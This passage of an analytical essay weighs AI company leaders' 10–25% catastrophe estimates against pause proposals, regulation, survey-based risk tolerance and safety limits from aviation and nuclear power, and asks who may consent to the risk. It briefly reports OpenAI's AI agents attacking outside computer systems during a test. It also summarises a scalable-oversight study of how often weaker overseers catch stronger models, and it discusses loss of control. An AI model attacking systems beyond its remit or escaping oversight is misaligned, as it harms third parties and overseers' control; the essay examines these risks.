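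Another objection is that the companies can't all be right about being safer than their rivals. A company reduces the risk if it is safer than the companies that would take its place, but five companies can't all be safer than the average of the other four. If all five believe this, at least one is wrong. The industry's history also gives reason to worry. Amodei recalled in the same interview that OpenAI itself began with promises to build AI in the right way. He left because he thought its leaders weren't doing so, and founded a competitor. Ilya Sutskever later left OpenAI and founded another, Safe Superintelligence. Each founder may have been right about the company he left, but their departures added two companies to the race.

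Amodei's best reply is that rivals copy Anthropic. He says other companies published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and that Anthropic freely shared its research on looking inside AI models, which had no commercial value for years. If Anthropic has made OpenAI and Google even slightly more careful, the reduction in total risk could outweigh the risk Anthropic itself adds. But imitation can also make companies less careful, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI both have safety policies that take competitors' behaviour into account. Mowshowitz thinks the standard at the "top" is still woefully inadequate. If he is right, that standard is a small benefit to set against a faster race. Amodei also concedes that a company can lead by example from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for staying at the front.

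The argument is also suspicious because it justifies doing what is already making its proponents rich. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes Amodei's January essay as a marketing message as well as a call to action, since the precautions that make Anthropic's models safer also make them more reliable, and businesses pay for reliability. Kahn doesn't think this makes Amodei insincere, but people have little incentive to look for mistakes in a belief that is both profitable and impossible to check.

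If Anyone Builds It makes a similar complaint about China. Researchers now often say they must build AI before China does, but according to the website, people didn't give that reason when OpenAI began. It could still be a good reason to continue today, even if it played no part in the decision to start. The website adds that anyone who truly feared both superintelligence and a Chinese victory would at least propose a treaty. That was a fair criticism of most AI leaders in 2025, but it is less fair to Amodei now, since he called in September 2026 for the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety.

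### Who would slow down if the others did

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that each chief executive of the main AI companies "wants to disarm" but can't do it alone, because investors would fire him. Some had said so in public and others had told Russell privately, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Russell wants governments to step in, and says that by allowing the AI race they let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth.

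If investors would replace a leader who stopped, his company would keep building and his decision would change very little. This argument applies better to Hassabis, who works for Google's parent company, than to Amodei, whose ordinary shareholders can't dismiss him. Russell's account is also second-hand, and a chief executive has good reason to sound reluctant when talking to a prominent critic, so what leaders do to reduce the pressure to continue is better evidence than what they say about it.

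Several leaders have said they would slow down together. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis told Bloomberg he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, and co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). Amodei, Pachocki and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from AI company employees (Fortune, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the "need to pace" AI with White House officials. In September, Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for slower development (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

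In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't consider Anthropic's June proposal a genuine call to slow down. He thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed, and said that Musk "would never slow down".

A leader's offer to slow down if others do is more believable if the leader also works on the conditions for accepting it. In an assurance problem, the main obstacle is that nobody can tell whether the others have slowed down. Amodei's September plan addresses this first by having each company give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so they can check what it is doing. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies, and the evaluators had begun work by November. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety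 standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says this would need government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

The plan is also a change of mind for Amodei, who wrote in January that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later he wrote that companies must slow down. He says he changed his view because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test. Neither event made competition less intense. If anything, faster progress raised the stakes of falling behind. His January view that slowing down was untenable therefore depended partly on how much danger he saw, and not only on what his competitors would do.

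OpenAI has shown that a company can pause alone for a while. Altman said the July attack, the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", forced the company to pause model training. Axios describes the pause as covering parts of its frontier development. By November OpenAI's best public model was again roughly level with Anthropic's, so the pause evidently didn't ruin the company. A pause of a year or more would do far more harm, but the claim that no company can slow down alone without serious damage to itself is too strong if it includes short pauses. Pachocki seems to agree. In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

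Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei has the order wrong. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as he could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a slowdown in the United States alone can't be enough. Amodei has offered mainly to slow down alongside others, which lowers Anthropic's risk of falling behind but also puts less pressure on others to act.

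Support for binding rules is another test, because a law that applies to every company removes the excuse that rivals would not hold back. In 2024, OpenAI opposed and Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says he had mixed feelings, because rules written before the dangers were clear might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic later backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that require companies to disclose more about safety. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, says Anthropic used its preference for narrowly targeted rules as a weapon against a bill that was already narrow.

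By June 2026 Amodei had gone much further, proposing that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones. But a power to block the most dangerous models would also heavily constrain Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable in the world, so self-interest alone does not convincingly explain the proposal.

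The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Hassabis also wants a body to review models before launch. By July, he, Amodei and Altman broadly agreed on the outline of regulation, according to Axios, and Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier now accepted outside testing. Testing is a much smaller concession than slowing down, since companies could keep racing as long as their models passed. Musk's record is the hardest to reconcile. He signed the 2023 call for a pause, supported SB 1047 and endorsed Amodei's appeal, but he also founded a new competitor and gave it one of the weaker safety policies in the industry.

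In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, but Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk did not. The ban would have covered their rivals too, so the argument that stopping alone would not help did not apply. The four men may have doubted that anyone could enforce the ban in China, or thought that its conditions would never be met.

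Amodei's November essay suggests a more basic disagreement. He calls a pause "undesirable" as well as infeasible. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first would disappear if every country stopped together. Competition may largely explain how fast he builds, but by his own account he would want to build AI even without competition.

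## The risk that the public, experts and regulators say is acceptable

Even without a race, building AI for its benefits would mean accepting some risk. In a few surveys, members of the public and government officials have said how much risk they would accept, and regulators have published limits for other hazards. These levels can be compared with the 10–25% chance of catastrophe that Amodei and others have given.

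### What Australians would accept

The most direct evidence about the public comes from the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from AI, which questioned 933 Australians. Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland psychologist who worked on the survey, reported that 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). The 2024 round recruited people from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age and state, and adjusted the answers to match the census. If the 2025 round used the same methods, its sample should resemble adult Australians in those respects.

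The aviation answer is weak evidence about extinction, because "AI systems" could include chatbots and medical software, and someone who wants those to be as reliable as an airliner may not have been thinking about extinction. Two other results are more useful. Half of the participants would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years.

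The 1% question matters because participants turned down two decades of extra life, whereas people who hear only about a danger will naturally say they want very little of it. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, 20 more years for everyone would justify a risk of up to 33%. The participants may have cared about future generations, who are left out of that calculation, or doubted the benefits. Only 23% of them trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

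The answer about delay also conflicts with Bostrom's model. At the death rate he uses, about 22% of people would die during a ten-year wait, while the delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by only 4.5 percentage points. Waiting would therefore do more harm than good if AI could otherwise have saved most of those people. Most Australians evidently don't think of advanced AI as an overdue cure for death.

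The survey also shows why a single answer shouldn't be treated as a precise limit. Commercial aviation kills about 150 of the world's eight billion people a year. A yearly extinction risk of one in 53 million would kill the same number on average, and would add up to about 1.4 in a million over 75 years. A 1% risk is some 7,000 times larger. Yet unless many participants were undecided, roughly half would have accepted a risk of 1% or more for the benefits on offer, so at least 44% of the sample must have wanted aviation-level safety and also been willing to take that risk. The 94% who wanted aviation-level safety show that people want AI to be very safe, but the 1% question is better evidence of how much catastrophic risk they would tolerate.

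### How the 4,000-fold gap arises

The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats Noetel's headline claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. He compares the lower figure to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. Since aviation kills about 150 people a year, the multiples imply about 600,000 and 4.5 million deaths a year from AI.

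Noetel's article doesn't show the calculation, but forecasts from a 2022 tournament come close to reproducing both numbers. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. AI experts gave 12% and 3%. Noetel cites the same 2% and 12%. Suppose that extinction kills all eight billion people and any lesser catastrophe kills 800 million. The superforecasters' estimates then give

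0.38% × 8 billion + 1.62% × 800 million ≈ 43 million expected deaths

Spread over 75 years, that is about 580,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times aviation's 150. The experts' estimates give 312 million expected deaths, or about 4.2 million a year, which is 28,000 times aviation's figure. The survey team may have used a different method, but any method has to convert the probability of a catastrophe into deaths per year.

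That conversion makes aviation's roughly 150 deaths a year look like the same kind of figure as the 580,000, which is an average over possible futures. The superforecasters estimate that no such catastrophe occurs in 98% of those futures. In the rest, hundreds of millions or billions of people die. About 70% of the expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction, so the multiple depends mostly on a very small probability that nobody can check. If the true chance of extinction were a tenth of that, the multiple would fall from 3,900 to about 1,700.

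Counting expected deaths can also understate the gap, because it treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, as Jones's model does. If extinction is worse, AI's risk is more than 4,000 times as bad.

The choice of aviation as the benchmark affects the result at least as much as the arithmetic does. People already put up with the risk of driving, and the World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. The superforecasters' estimate for AI implies about half as many deaths as road crashes cause, and the experts' estimate implies three and a half times as many as road crashes. For one person, the superforecasters' estimate is a risk of about one in 14,000 a year, the same as taking six flights a day.

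The forecasting tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, so even its best forecasters were judging a much less advanced technology. Also, 42% of its experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That may explain part of the difference between the two groups' forecasts, and therefore between the figures of 4,000 and 30,000.

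### Officials who gave both a risk and a limit

A survey of American national security practitioners suits this comparison better because the same people estimated how likely an AI catastrophe is and said how much risk society should accept. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations through professional networks, and 111 people completed the survey between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

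*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives results from a survey the think tank ran. In the survey, 40% of participants put the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050 at 5% or higher. Participants also said how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading the world in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

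Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than the limit they thought society should accept, nine (16%) put the two in the same range, and 22 (39%) put the risk in a lower range. The press release says "a majority of national security experts" saw the risk as at or above their tolerance. That majority is 34 of the 111 participants, and it includes the nine who chose the same range for both, whose exact estimates could have been above or below their exact limits.

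Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may contain too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the AI race, supported the survey. The percentages therefore may not represent the view of the whole security establishment. Still, informed respondents who were told to consider both the benefits of leadership and the danger disagreed greatly about how much risk is acceptable.

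Their limits also apply to a smaller disaster than extinction. Ten million deaths would be about one in 800 people alive, and humanity would recover. A participant who would accept a 5% chance of that might accept only a much smaller chance of extinction, so the few who set the limit at 20% or higher haven't endorsed a 20% chance that everyone dies. Most participants thought the probability of extinction over the next 50 years was below 1%.

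In January 2026 the Pentagon, where many of the participants had worked, stated in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This official statement about acceptable risk contains no number and sets no point at which the balance would change. Officials can consider the danger too high while their institution decides to go faster, and the same can happen in an AI company.

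Participants agreed much more about specific actions than about probabilities. For instance, 96% said that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions to forbid whatever the odds may be more urgent than agreeing on a level of risk. People can follow such rules without estimating a probability. But the rules don't settle whether to build superintelligence, which could be dangerous even if nobody connected it to a weapon.

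Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about the danger without asking how much risk is acceptable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reports that participants disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In a separate survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing human-level AI. This shows a preference for caution, but not what balance they would accept.

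### Russell's limit for extinction

In pretrial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Stuart Russell said that the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He wanted confidence that AI was no more dangerous than background risks such as asteroids. He had heard nothing from company leaders or other experts to suggest that the risk was anywhere near that low.

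To compare this limit with a 25% total risk, one has to choose a period. If the risk is the same every year for thirty years, and the chance of surviving all of them is 75%, the yearly risk is

1 − 0.75^(1/30) ≈ 0.95%

That is about 950,000 times Russell's limit. A 10% risk over the same period is 0.35% a year, or about 350,000 times the limit.

These multiples assume that the whole probability refers to extinction, but Amodei's 25% probably doesn't refer only to that. If extinction accounted for just a hundredth of it, the total extinction risk would be 0.25%, still about 8,300 times the limit. Even spread over a century, a 25% extinction risk would exceed the limit by a factor of nearly 290,000.

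Russell's limit is uncertain because it was his own judgment of what people would accept, and he didn't cite a survey. His comparison with asteroids matches an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of extinction from asteroids and comets at about one in a million per century in *The Precipice* (2020). But Ord's estimate for all natural hazards together, mainly enormous volcanic eruptions, was one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million a year. If the risk from AI only had to be as low as the risk from all natural hazards, the limit would be a hundred times higher. A yearly risk of 0.95% would still be about 9,500 times that limit.

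There is also no obvious reason why the level of a natural hazard should determine how much risk to take for a benefit, since asteroids bring no benefit and AI might cure diseases. Russell's reasoning works best as a rule that people shouldn't make extinction noticeably more likely than it already is. Someone who expects very large benefits from AI could reasonably reject that rule, but would then need to propose another limit.

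### Limits for reactors and aircraft

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. Americans had roughly a one in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allows reactor accidents to add about a one in two million chance of immediate death each year. A separate goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer in the same way.

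The Commission also uses more practical targets for the plant itself. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met the first target, a core would be severely damaged somewhere about every 23 years.

Russell's limit is a thousand times stricter than the nuclear target for a large release, but extinction is far more than a thousand times worse. A one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that killed 10,000 people would cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year. Extinction at Russell's limit would cause an average of 80. His limit therefore allows more expected deaths than the nuclear target, though only about half as many as aviation actually causes.

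Aircraft designers work to an even smaller number. JDA Solutions' *The promise of AI’s power*, an article by an aviation consultancy, discusses applying aviation's standard of one in a billion to AI. In aircraft certification, that is the highest acceptable probability, per hour of flight, of a failure that would destroy the aircraft. Regulators derived it from the accident record. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Assuming that a large aircraft had around a hundred possible failures of this kind, the regulators divided the remaining risk equally among them:

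(1 in a million) × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion

Aviation regulators set a limit for the whole aircraft and gave each part a share. The same method could help with the problem of five AI companies that each claim to add no risk. If governments divided Russell's limit equally among them, each company would be allowed a yearly extinction risk of one in 500 million, and none could excuse its share by pointing to the others. But engineers can test a part until they know how often it fails, while nobody can measure how often a superintelligence would escape control.

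*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that AI developers mostly avoid that difficulty by using their capability thresholds as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. Governments have also acted without a numerical limit. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a survey completed shortly before, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. If a government decides that a model is too dangerous without saying what level of danger it would accept, companies have no limit to design for.

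### The bomb and the atmosphere

In one well-known case, scientists had to decide whether to go ahead with something that might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, suggested that its heat could start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans and burn the whole planet. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. The question came up again before the first test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

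Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report completed in 1946. They compared how quickly burning nitrogen would produce energy with how quickly it would lose it, mainly as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature they considered, so any reaction would die out. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

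Their report gives no probability of disaster. The famous figure of about three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the bomb project. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later rejected such stories, insisting that ignition was impossible and that probability had nothing to do with it.

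The foreword to the national security survey says Compton had to estimate the odds, but in Buck's account, three in a million was mainly the limit above which he would stop. If she reported him correctly, this is a rare example of a person with real influence over a dangerous project stating the risk of extinction he would accept. But she published her account 14 years after the test, so it is weak evidence of what he decided at the time.

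A 25% extinction risk would be about 83,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million. That limit is itself 300 times the annual risk Russell would allow, although Compton was considering a single wartime test and feared that Germany might build a bomb first.

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, proposed that AI companies calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that people lose control of superintelligence. His own estimate of the constant was above 90%. He argued that companies needed to do more than feel good about their chances.

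Tegmark and three students took a step towards such a calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). They measured how well AI models of different abilities performed in four games in which one side tries to oversee or catch the other. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. They estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker in general ability would succeed about 52% of the time in debates, but only 9–14% in the other three games.

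These results measure how fast oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. Turning them into a probability of losing control of the world requires many further assumptions about how closely the games resemble reality and what other protections people would have. The bomb's physicists could compare two rates of energy, but AI researchers have no equivalent test, so two careful companies could calculate very different Compton constants. Publishing the calculations would still let outsiders see which assumptions made a company confident enough to continue.

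### How far the comparison holds

The table compares a 25% risk of extinction with the limits discussed above. For yearly limits, it spreads the 25% over thirty years. Several of the limits are for harms much smaller than extinction.

| Origin of the limit | What it covers | Limit | How many times larger 25% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million a year | 950,000 |
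| Aviation's yearly deaths, divided among everyone alive | One person's death | 1 in 53 million a year | 510,000 |
| Compton, according to Buck | Destruction of the earth | 3 in a million for one test | 83,000 |
| US nuclear safety goal | Immediate death of someone living near a reactor | 1 in 2 million a year | 19,000 |
| Half of the Australian sample | Catastrophe, in exchange for large benefits | Below 1% in total | More than 25 |
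| 35% of the national security sample | More than 10 million deaths by 2050 | Below 1% in total | More than 25 |

The very large multiples all come from standards for other hazards or from one person's judgment. When people considered AI's benefits and chose a limit, the gap between that limit and the leaders' estimates was far smaller. Amodei's lower estimate of 10% is ten times the 1% that half of the Australians would not accept. This may be partly because few survey questions offer an answer as low as one in a million, so someone who would accept only that much is counted in the group below 1%.

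People also find very small probabilities hard to judge. When researchers asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction, the median answer ranged from 5% to one in 15 million, depending on the wording of the question. These answers differ by a factor of 750,000, almost as large as the gap between 25% and Russell's limit. The participants were estimating a risk, not choosing a limit, but there is little reason to think they would choose limits more consistently. An answer of "less than 1%" is probably good evidence that someone considers 25% far too high, but it is little help in judging whether they would accept one in a thousand or one in a million.

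What people do can also differ from what they say, which was the difficulty with both Starr's accident statistics and Fischhoff's questionnaires. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% considered it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters considered extinction likely but ranked other issues higher. Someone who won't vote or campaign on the issue may be less opposed to the risk than their answers suggest.

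But voters have little power over AI, and most elections offer no candidate whose victory would remove the danger. A person who feels helpless may focus on prices or health care without accepting the risk of extinction. Concern was also rising by the time of later polls. In September 2026, about two-thirds of respondents in one poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

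A defender of the companies could object that conventional safety limits don't account for AI's unusually large potential benefits. Other power stations could supply the electricity a reactor provides, so a regulator gives up little by requiring the reactor to be extremely safe. If advanced AI could double the human lifespan, a limit borrowed from reactors would ignore most of what people stood to gain. This is a good reason not to apply Russell's limit mechanically. The objection is weaker against the Australian survey, in which half of the participants refused a 1% risk even when offered longer life and a solution to climate change.

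CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were optimistic about AI's contribution to science and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% thought the risks outweighed the potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024, while 34% thought the opposite. Together, the surveys suggest that most people would accept some danger in return for AI's benefits, but that few would knowingly accept a 10% or 25% chance of extinction.

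No published survey appears to have asked the heads of the frontier AI companies for both their probability of catastrophe and the highest probability they would accept. Amodei has come closest to stating a limit, by agreeing that 25% was too high. A survey could ask each leader how high a risk of extinction would make him stop, assuming every competitor would stop too.

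## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

Even if AI's benefits justified a large risk, a company wouldn't necessarily be entitled to take it. In February 2026 Stuart Russell accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance of death, near the middle of Amodei's 10–25% range. Unlike someone who plays Russian roulette, however, an AI company imposes the risk on other people.

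Russell blames governments more than executives, who he thinks are trapped by market forces (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Russell was speaking at an international AI summit, and the three earlier summits in the series had produced only voluntary agreements, Courthouse News reported.

### The argument from consent

Russell's charge rests on an argument about consent. Companies that build dangerous AI impose the risk on everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot and can't escape the danger by avoiding AI or moving abroad. Nobody asked those people to agree to the risk, and nobody pays them for it the way mining companies pay miners for dangerous work. The gains go first to the builders, who collect salaries and shares long before anyone knows the outcome. If this argument is right, a company needs permission from someone entitled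 to speak for the people at risk, as well as a favourable calculation of risks and benefits. Even in Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, a surgeon who is right that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent.

The claim about gains is the weakest part of the argument, because many people already benefit from AI, and a cure for a common cancer would help far more people than Anthropic's shareholders. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim, since imposing a serious risk of death on someone without asking would need a justification even if everyone shared the benefits equally. Unequal gains make the problem worse, because the person judging whether the risk is worthwhile has a financial interest in the answer.

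A company that harms people who never agreed to a risk can usually compensate them afterwards, but that would not work for an AI catastrophe. Anthropic's amended share-sale prospectus, as quoted in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. A company therefore needs permission before it takes the risk.

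Growiec and Prettner worry that a few people who seem unusually willing to bear existential risk may override everyone else's preferences. Their results imply that if AI company leaders had logarithmic utility and the public had the utility curvature that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the leaders would think a 25% risk worth taking, while the public would think it about 90 times too high. With Jones's more moderate valuation of life, the disagreement would be smaller but still large. Nobody has measured the leaders' attitudes to risk, so the idea that they are unusual remains a conjecture.

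The same problem could arise even if the leaders were no bolder than anyone else, because only one of them has to go ahead. Suppose five groups could each build superintelligence, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of deciding that the benefits outweigh the danger. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even though each group would probably refuse. Growiec and Prettner doubt that the world could leave such a powerful technology unused for long, since motivated people could still exploit it. They also expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, so the people overruled could not change the decision later.

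In established high-risk industries, regulators usually decide how much risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues say that regulators should set society's risk tolerance for AI through democratically legitimate processes, much as the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than aircraft makers, sets the limit for catastrophic failures in flight. Until AI has such a regulator, they want each developer to state its own tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. No frontier company has fully stated its tolerance, so the public has no proposed limit to accept or reject.

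### Other technologies, and the cost of delay

A defender of the companies could raise a good objection to requiring everyone's individual consent. Every powerful technology imposes risk, and if every pedestrian endangered by drivers and every neighbour endangered by a reactor had a veto, there would be no cars or reactors. But legislatures and regulators set the speed limits and reactor standards, so the objection doesn't show that the companies may choose the level of risk themselves.

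A defender could strengthen the reply by pointing to aviation. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States didn't begin licensing pilots and aircraft nationally until the 1920s. New technologies often appear before anyone regulates them, and strict rules in 1903 might have prevented aviation from developing at all. But early crashes killed a few people at a time, and regulators could learn from each one. An industry can safely start without rules only if people can still write them after its first serious accident.

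If superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it would also impose deaths on people who didn't choose the delay. Someone dying of cancer would have as much reason to object to a ten-year pause as others have to object to a gamble with their lives. However, most moral and legal traditions treat killing someone as worse than failing to save them, which favours waiting.

The patient's objection shows that stopping needs a justification too, but it doesn't give companies the right to decide. Most participants in the Australian survey supported a ten-year delay to reduce the risk, so most of the people a company might claim to be hurrying for would apparently prefer it to wait. A majority can still be unfair to the old and the sick, who have the most to gain from speed. Chief executives who hurry for their sake haven't asked them what they want, so that possible unfairness is a reason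 to give them a strong voice in a public decision.

### Requests for regulation

Several leaders can point out that they have asked governments to regulate them. Amodei has proposed letting the government block dangerous models, including his own. In September 2026, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson then said governments have "an important role to play" in setting safety standards, but wanted policies that applied to the whole industry, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

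These requests count in the leaders' favour, particularly when the rules they propose would be costly to their own companies, but they don't amount to permission. A builder who applies for a permit and starts digging before the council has answered respects its authority less than one who waits. Competition may explain why he started, but he still has no permit.

Some critics also doubt that the companies want strong rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others signed a letter that warned of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks and asked for more government investment. *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, accuses the signatories of fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards at the same time. The accusation groups the companies together, although their records differ. For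 example, Anthropic backed state disclosure laws, and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047.

The companies' agreement with the federal government is weak. In September OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks as they train and release models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the accord sets no mandatory timeline and no penalty.

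### Whether government inaction counts as consent

The companies' best claim to permission is that elected governments have heard the warnings and let development continue. In the United States this has partly been deliberate policy, and an elected president's policy has some democratic authority even if it is a bad one. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Trump wants the country to stay ahead of China and has encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he has also said he is open to more guardrails. According to Bove, his administration has tried to scrap most state AI laws. The Pentagon has declared that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. In June the government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, which showed that it could intervene when it wanted to.

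The United States government can accept the risk only on behalf of its own population, which is about 4% of the world's. Other governments disagree with it, and with each other, about regulation. Bove describes China and the European Union as regulating more strictly, and India as largely leaving companies alone.

American officials also disagree with one another. Florida has asked for outside oversight of OpenAI's new models, and eight states that sued the company in October want a court to bar it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values. The Democrats, who have stressed the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress in November, so if officials' silence has amounted to permission, that permission may not last long.

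A legislature's failure to act is also hard to interpret. The legislature may accept the danger, or it may doubt the warnings, be unable to agree on a bill, or expect someone else to deal with the problem. No government has said that it accepts a 25% chance of catastrophe, or even a 1% chance. Government inaction has left companies free to continue, but it is very weak evidence that the public, or even the government, has agreed to the level of risk the leaders describe.

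An explicit vote would be much better evidence, but a majority in one country could not decide for the rest of the world, and future generations cannot vote. An international agreement would come closer to the permission the argument requires.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

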